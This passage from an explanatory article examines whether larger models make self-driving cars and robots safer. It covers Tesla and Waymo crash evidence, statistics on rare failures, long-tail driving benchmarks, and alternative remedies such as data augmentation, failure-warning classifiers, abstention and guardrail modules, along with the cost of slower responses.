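The agency has since moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall. In its July 2026 *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for test results in fog, smoke and glare, for comparisons between software versions, and for an explanation of a 2024 change that turned a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*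 described the analysis as still under way and reported no recall from it.

NHTSA's letter also quotes a Tesla post which says that the company's cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". The fleet surely encounters many rare situations, but Tesla still has to find them in the data, label them correctly and train the model to respond well. Even then, if glare hides a stopped car from the camera, a larger model can't restore the missing detail, so it has to detect that its view is blocked and slow down or warn the driver.

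### How a good average can hide a weakness

Waymo's low injury rate and its failures in unusual conditions are compatible, because unusual conditions make up very few of the miles. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles and has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic, while human drivers have 3.8. On 10,000 of those miles the cars meet police directing traffic by hand. There, the fleet has 50 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 10. (Apart from the human average, which is close to Waymo's figure, these numbers are invented.)

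The fleet would be five times as dangerous as human drivers in that situation, but it would have only half a crash near police officers on average, compared with about 50 in ordinary traffic. Human drivers would have about 380 crashes in total, so the fleet would have 87% fewer with or without the weakness. The weakness would show in the fleet's crash total only if ordinary crashes became much rarer, as with the error floor described earlier, or if the company began to serve roadworks and accident scenes, where police direct traffic all day.

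### What a run without failures proves

Testers who want to show that failures are rare face a simple problem of arithmetic. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

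If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A robot that folds 200 boxes without a mistake could therefore still have a failure rate of 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

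He and colleagues cite one failure per 10,000 items as a threshold for large-scale use of robots that handle objects. For aircraft, they cite one failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by direct testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which isn't feasible, so engineers need other evidence, such as mathematical proofs about parts of the system or simulations that concentrate on dangerous cases.

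Even 30,000 successful trials say little about conditions that seldom occur in them:

| How often the condition occurs | Trials with the condition | Upper bound on failures in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 trials | 300 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 30 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | 3 | 63% |

He et al. define a system's remaining risk as an average over all the situations it meets, so a proof that this risk is below some threshold would not rule out frequent failure in a rare situation. A household robot could meet a threshold of 1 in 10,000 overall and still fail in more than half of all kitchen fires. A buyer who cares about fires would need a separate threshold for them.

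The rule also assumes that one trial's result doesn't affect another's. That wasn't true in the San Francisco power cut, when each car that waited for a remote worker made the queue longer for the rest. The dependence can also be less obvious. If testers run 1,000 trials in each of 30 kitchens and the robot's failures depend mainly on the kitchen, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 30,000. Replacing the model starts the count again, unless the developer can show that the old results still apply.

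### Driving tests built from rare scenes

Researchers can build a test entirely from rare conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected 151 difficult moments from a Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations. For each moment, human annotators compared a driving model's planned path with the path an expert driver took, and judged whether the model's path added a danger. Software then sorted the dangers into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the results.

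| Planner | Average distance from the expert's path | Scenes with an added danger | Scenes with an added collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the expert's path but added a danger most often. A small deviation towards a cyclist is worse than a large one into an empty lane, but the average distance from the expert's path doesn't reflect that. An existing score based on human ratings measured safety no better. Even among the highest-rated paths, 40% added a danger.

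The annotators had instructions to mark every plausible danger, and about half of Poutine's problems were low-quality driving rather than, say, a collision risk or a failure to give way. The 65% is therefore not the share of unusual situations in which Poutine would crash. The expert scores perfectly by definition, because the test only counts dangers that the expert's path doesn't have. A second good driver's path would probably have a few such dangers too, so a fair comparison with people would need to include a second driver.

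Sun and colleagues also found that the planners tended to fail in the same scenes, with an overlap of 73%. Two random sets of scenes as large as Poutine's and RAP's would overlap by about 40%, so some scenes seem to be hard for different designs. Using a second model to check the first may therefore add less safety than hoped, since both may miss the same danger. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Poutine builds on a pretrained vision-language model and RAP is a more conventional planner. It shows only that building on a pretrained vision-language model doesn't guarantee safer paths.

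### Would a larger model have done better?

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed California freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he was asleep and that FSD was on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and police had not released the software version. Even with full records, a single crash could show only that one system can fail in this situation. It couldn't establish that Tesla's model is too small or that large models are unsafe, because it wouldn't show how often this system fails or how often one with a smaller or larger model would.

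The causes of the other failures also suggest different remedies. A model with more capacity might learn that an officer's signal still applies when a truck blocks the view, though training the existing model on recordings of such moments might work as well. A larger model would have eased Waymo's shortage of remote workers during the power cut only if the cars had needed less help.

Waymo's safety page doesn't provide a before-and-after record, which would be better evidence. It combines all software versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. The closest substitute is to compare two editions of the page. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles (Chowdhry, 2026, in *Waymo*), and the company reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes as it did 100 million miles later. The page doesn't link either period to a model's size.

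NHTSA has asked Tesla for something more useful, the expected and actual fall in the crash rate from each relevant update. Even a clear fall after Tesla released a larger model would not show that size caused it. A fair comparison would have to hold several other things constant:

- The cars' hardware has to be the same. Elon Musk said in December 2026 that Tesla's older computer has about one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, as Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports. If only newer cars can run a larger model, the comparison is also between new cars and old ones.
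- Both models should learn from the same data with the same training method, and the warnings and other software around them should not change.
- The cars need to drive on the same roads, in the same weather and at the same times of day. Drivers who turn FSD off in fog would otherwise make it look safer than it is.
- Human supervision has to be equally good. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* mentions 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. A model that makes fewer mistakes may lead more drivers to stop paying attention, so crashes could rise even though the model has improved.

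A company could achieve most of this by assigning the two models at random to identical cars during the same months. At Waymo's present crash rate, each model would have to drive about 73 million miles for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting that the larger one halves the rate of injury crashes. For serious injuries, each would need more than 4 billion miles, about 16 times the distance Waymo's cars have driven so far. A difference that appears only when police direct traffic would take even longer to detect.

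Simulating reconstructed crashes would be a cheaper way to compare small and large models. Waymo has simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own system in place of one of the human drivers. The system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A developer could run a small and a large model through the same reconstructions, and add scenes such as the hidden police officer and the nine Tesla crashes. The simulated camera images would have to reproduce glare and dust accurately, or both models might avoid crashes in simulation that they would fail to avoid on the road.

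## What other remedies achieve, and what size costs

A developer can also keep a robot model the same size and change its training scenes, its fine-tuning or the software around it. Few studies compare these remedies directly with adding parameters, but several use benchmarks that already have scores for models of different sizes.

### Training on altered scenes

Fei and colleagues generated extra training data by replaying old demonstrations. They ran the recorded LIBERO actions again in scenes with new lighting, textures, camera angles or extra objects, and kept the runs that still succeeded. They also reworded instructions and added image noise. This gave them more than 20,000 recordings, about ten times the number of original demonstrations. They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT for another 100,000 steps and tested it on LIBERO-Plus:

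| Change in the test | Before | After | Varied in the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Extra objects only |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |
| All changes | 67.9% | 79.5% | |

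The camera tests, where failures fell from 44% to 7%, account for about half of the overall gain. Achieving the same reduction through size alone would take about 240 times as many parameters, or 1.7 trillion for a model of this size, if failures fell with size at Sartor and Thompson's pooled exponent of −0.331. The comparison is rough because that exponent comes from other models and tasks, but no group in these studies has built a robot model anywhere near that large.

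However, the training scenes resembled the test scenes. Fei and colleagues used different textures and noise settings, but the camera angles were only 5 degrees away from those in the test. The result shows that a model can learn to cope with a change its developers anticipated. Tests that changed the robot's starting pose are a better guide to unanticipated changes, because the new recordings never varied it. Success in those tests rose by 9 points, but the model still failed in 70% of runs. Some of that rise may come from the longer training, because the comparison has no control model trained for another 100,000 steps on the original demonstrations.

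Replay can't teach new movements. An old recording still works when the camera angle changes, because the right action stays the same, but if the bowl moves, the arm has to move differently. Fei and colleagues excluded cases where the target object had moved because they couldn't automatically generate reliable movements for them, so their remedy doesn't address the change that made CLAP policies of every size fail. Many emergencies also require movements that no existing recording contains, and someone would have to demonstrate those.

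### Changing the model without enlarging it

Fine-tuning on robot data can damage what a model learned in pretraining. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) made three changes to prevent this, none of which adds parameters to OpenVLA. They froze one of OpenVLA's two vision networks so that robot training could not alter it. They wrote each movement in ordinary digits, such as 0.0312, instead of rarely used tokens. They also filled half of each training batch with general questions and answers about images.

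Grover and colleagues' method raised OpenVLA's success rate from 52% to 77% in simulated scenes with varied backgrounds, lighting, objects and camera positions. In scenes that closely matched its training data, the rate rose more, from 35% to 78%. π0's success rate rose by about 7 percentage points in both kinds of scene. The method improved both models, but these averages don't show that it made them less dependent on familiar conditions.

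The frozen network gives better evidence on that question. With the other two changes already in place, freezing the network made almost no difference in familiar scenes (78.5% against 78.2%), but raised the success rate in varied scenes from 73% to 77%. Freezing mattered more when the researchers reworded an instruction to pick up a can. The original OpenVLA retained 33% of its success rate, the version without the frozen network 80%, and the full version 94%.

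The digits alone are less effective. When Ishitoya and colleagues used them on a 2-billion-parameter model, its standard LIBERO score rose from 76% to 81%. Grover and colleagues report that combining the digits with the extra vision network makes each prediction take 50 to 130% longer. Preserving pretrained knowledge can therefore make a robot slower to react.

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model robust to blurred and noisy images without extra data. They found that such images disturbed the model's internal features most in the small network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. They replaced this network with one that measures which features vary together across the image. An object's features tend to vary together and random noise doesn't, so the new network can suppress features that vary on their own. An ordinary network runs alongside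 it to preserve the fine detail that precise movements need.

Fu and colleagues tested the result on LIBERO with up to 19 kinds of image damage, including blur, fog and sensor noise. The figures below are averages over the four task groups and the three most severe levels of damage.

| Model | Size | Clean images | Damaged images | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7B | 70% | 19% | 28% |
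| OpenVLA-OFT | 7B | 96% | 73% | 77% |
| π0.5 | 3B | 97% | 76% | 79% |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5B | 96% | 59% | 61% |
| StableVLA | 0.5B | 97% | 79% | 82% |

VLA-Adapter has the same design but uses an ordinary connecting network, so the new network probably caused the 20-point gain. It halved the failures while adding about 2% more parameters. OpenVLA-OFT is 14 times as large and did slightly worse, although its training also differs. However, Fu and colleagues adjusted a setting of the new network separately for different kinds of task, which may have raised its scores somewhat.

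On a real two-armed robot, the larger model, π0.5, kept its lead over StableVLA when camera images were degraded. Fu and colleagues added digital noise and blur to the images, smeared oil on the lens or covered it with plastic. Averaged over four tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 82.5% to 48%, and StableVLA's from 60% to 44%. StableVLA retained more of its performance (74% against 58%), but π0.5 completed more runs with degraded images on three of the four tasks. With only ten trials per task and condition, the difference between 48% and 44% could be chance.

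These tests cover only image damage that carries no information. Smoke from a burning pan also degrades an image, but it is a sign of danger, and a robot that only filtered it out would keep cooking.

### Learning from experience and corrections

A robot can also improve by practising. RIPT-VLA, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra trial-and-error training, attempts a task several times from the same starting state, and training then makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the method discards that starting state.

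This practice in familiar scenes did not raise the model's LIBERO-Plus score. Its standard LIBERO score hardly changed either (97.5%, against 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT), so the standard tasks may have left too little to learn. For rare hazards, the discarded starting states are a bigger problem, because a robot that never deals correctly with a pan fire learns nothing from practising it. The reward also counts only completed tasks, so it gives no weight to harm.

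A person can fill this gap by demonstrating the response that the robot never finds. So far this has not required a larger model, but the results depend heavily on how closely the demonstrations match the test. Liu and colleagues' recordings of recoveries helped only a little, whereas in HazardArena, demonstrations of withdrawing from the test tasks prevented most of π0's dangerous completions.

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, trained π\*0.6, a version of its π0.6 model, on experience from real robots. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.6 also has a larger backbone than π0.5, with 5 billion parameters. Any improvement from π0.5 to π\*0.6 therefore combines the effects of size and experience. Comparing π0.6 before and after this training would better isolate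 the effect of experience.

### Warning of a failure

Separate software can check for signs that a model is about to fail. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded the activity in one layer of OpenVLA at each step. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the steps just before a failure, using runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. The rectangle had cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%.

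In failed runs where the researchers covered part of the camera image, the classifier scored a step shortly before the failure higher than an earlier step about 97% of the time (chance would be 50%). When they shifted the image instead, the figure fell to 69%. The 97% is probably too high for new situations, because the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting states.

The classifier also gave many false alarms, with about 3.3 warnings per run on unaltered images. OpenVLA failed in 43% of ordinary runs, so some warnings may have been justified, but the classifier still gave several for each failure. If every warning went to a remote worker, a fleet of such robots could produce the kind of backlog that stopped Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

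### Declining to act

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that can refuse to carry out a movement. Some systems generate several possible movements and carry out the one with the best score, which doesn't help when all of them are dangerous. BOKBO adds a small network that estimates the risk of the chosen movement. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot doesn't carry it out.

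A movement counts as a violation mainly when its contact force exceeds a limit that Singh and colleagues derived from demonstrations of the same task. The limit for picking up butter is 260 newtons, about the weight of 26 kg, because the demonstrations involved a lot of force. A violation therefore means that the force was unusually high for the task, not necessarily that it was dangerous to a person.

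BOKBO sets the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses a sample of past decisions to limit the rate of future violations. The method assumes that new decisions come from the same distribution as the sample. In simulation, abstention reduced violations from 8.6% to 3.1% of executed movements, and the robot still acted in 80% of cases. A simple threshold without a guarantee did almost as well on average (3.4%), but in unlucky splits of the data its violation rate reached 14%, compared with 6% for BOKBO.

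Singh and colleagues then changed the conditions while aiming for at most 5% violations:

| Test condition | Median violation rate | Movements executed | Data splits within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the calibration sample | 2.7% | 78% | 86% |
| Harder setting of the same tasks | 4.1% | 71% | 81% |
| Different objects | 3.8% | 69% | 78% |
| Different group of tasks | 4.4% | 72% | 79% |
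| More noise than in the calibration sample | 8.7% | 84% | 34% |

The median stayed below the limit under three shifts. (Singh and colleagues count four, apparently including the unchanged condition.) The noise in the last row is random variation that the system adds to the model's action to generate alternatives. The calibration sample covered noise levels up to 0.20. Violations reached 5.4% at 0.21 and 8.7% at 0.25. The robot also abstained less often, although more of its movements were dangerous. An operator who saw fewer interruptions might well conclude that the robot had become safer.

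New tasks also caused problems. Singh and colleagues trained the risk network on seven tasks and tested it on three others, where the median violation rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. When they used a risk network trained on OpenVLA-OFT with π0-FAST, without retraining it, only 42% of the data splits stayed within the limit. A developer who replaces a robot's model with a larger one would therefore have to recalibrate this safeguard.

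The guarantee is weaker than Singh and colleagues claim. Their threshold limits violations as a share of all decisions, including those in which the robot abstains. If the robot acts in 80% of cases, a 5% limit allows violations in up to 6.25% of executed movements.

Measuring disagreement among the model's alternative movements requires no extra network, but in two studies this disagreement was at best a modest sign of danger. In Singh and colleagues' tests, it followed the added noise almost perfectly but had practically no relation to violations. It became somewhat informative when they sampled the alternatives from the model's own probabilities, though still less so than the trained risk network. Mahato and Ren found that variation in OpenVLA's actions predicted failure no better than chance.

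### Guardrails outside the model

Abstaining can also be dangerous. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its gripper. They propose a system of separate modules. A monitor marks a zone around the child with a radius of 1 metre because the pan is hot, although 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid an ordinary collision. A "decision gate" approves the plan only if the robot can keep out of that zone, and an "action gate" slows the arm and steers it to a more distant counter.

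They argue for such modules because training data rarely contain catastrophic failures, so a model can meet a hazard it never learned to handle. Without an outside check, its command goes straight to the motors. They also argue that one check isn't enough, because a collision filter can't recognize that handing someone a knife is dangerous in some contexts, and a language model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. Separate modules also let developers test and replace one check without retraining the rest.

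The argument is plausible, but Kim and colleagues don't test the design in experiments, and the modules may fail at the same time as the model they check. A fixed limit on speed or force applies whatever the camera shows, but the zone around the child exists only if the monitor detects the child. If glare hides the child from the camera, a check that uses the same image will miss the child too.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different developers may share training data and fail on the same scenes. Sun and colleagues' driving planners tended to fail in the same scenes despite their different designs, which suggests that the problem is real. One partial answer in the proposal is to give the monitor its own sensors. A distance sensor could detect an obstacle that the camera misses, but it wouldn't identify the object in the robot's gripper as a knife.

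### What a slow model costs

Larger models also tend to take longer to make each decision. Ishitoya and colleagues measured how long CLAP takes to turn one observation into eight movements on a consumer graphics card, using code compiled for speed. The last column shows how far an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, a slow walking pace, travels in that time.

| Size | Time per query | Distance the obstacle travels |
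|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1.3 s | 0.7 m |
| 2B | 1.9 s | 1.0 m |
| 4B | 3.9 s | 1.9 m |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, a child could cross the 1-metre zone before the robot makes its next decision. The zone would have to grow by the distance the child can cover during the delay, which may leave the robot no room to move in a small kitchen.

The reaction time can be twice as long as a single query. If a person steps in just after the camera takes an image, the model finishes the current query, the robot carries out the eight movements, and a second query must finish before the robot can respond. For the 4B model, the two queries alone take 7.7 seconds, enough for a person to walk almost 4 metres. Ishitoya and colleagues also give its speed as about two actions per second, but it receives a new image at most once every 3.9 seconds.

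Delay depends on output length as well as model size. OpenVLA is larger than all three CLAP models but needs only about a sixth of a second per query, because it outputs seven tokens for a single movement. CLAP writes a description of about 37 tokens and then 56 numbers. Without compilation, CLAP's 0.8B and 2B versions took almost the same time (4.2 and 4.3 seconds), so output length mattered more than the number of parameters.

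LIBERO-MOR gives some idea of how delay affects performance. When Chen and colleagues delayed the commands to the robot's motors, the seven models retained 47.7% of their success on average, with a range of 42% to 59%. When they dropped some commands instead, the models retained 70% on average. Delay probably does more harm because a late command responds to a scene that has already changed. The researchers set the delays themselves, so the result doesn't measure how slow any particular model is. Some of the loss may also come from the unexplained difference between this benchmark's normal and altered runs.

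### Ways to react sooner

Action chunks can remove the pauses between queries, but they don't help with surprises, because the robot is still acting on an old image. In Liu and colleagues' tests, longer chunks also made the robot less likely to recover from mistakes.

Faster decoding shortens the delay itself. Compiling the code cut the 0.8B CLAP model's time from 4.2 to 1.3 seconds, but the 4B model's only from 6.0 to 3.9. The larger model took 1.4 times as long as the smaller one before compiling and 2.9 times as long afterwards. Size can therefore matter more once developers remove other sources of delay. Models such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0 generate a whole chunk in parallel instead of one token at a time. Ishitoya and colleagues mention two further options they did not try: storing the parameters with fewer bits, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and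 the large model checks them together.

Another approach puts a small, fast controller under a large, slow model. In Kim and colleagues' proposal, the action gate can slow the arm or widen its distance from people while the decision gate is still running. BOKBO, a small check, takes about 18 milliseconds on a computer small enough to fit in a robot, and an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s travels 9 millimetres in that time. But BOKBO can only check a movement that the VLA has already generated, so a controller that reacts to people would need its own sensor readings.

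With this arrangement, the small controller alone decides what the robot does in the first seconds of an emergency. This works if a simple response is safe for that long. An arm with an empty gripper can stop when someone reaches into its workspace and wait for the larger model. But if someone bumps the arm while it is pouring boiling water, stopping may leave the water pouring, and the larger model may respond too late. Extra parameters are more useful for decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as choosing where to put down a hot pan.
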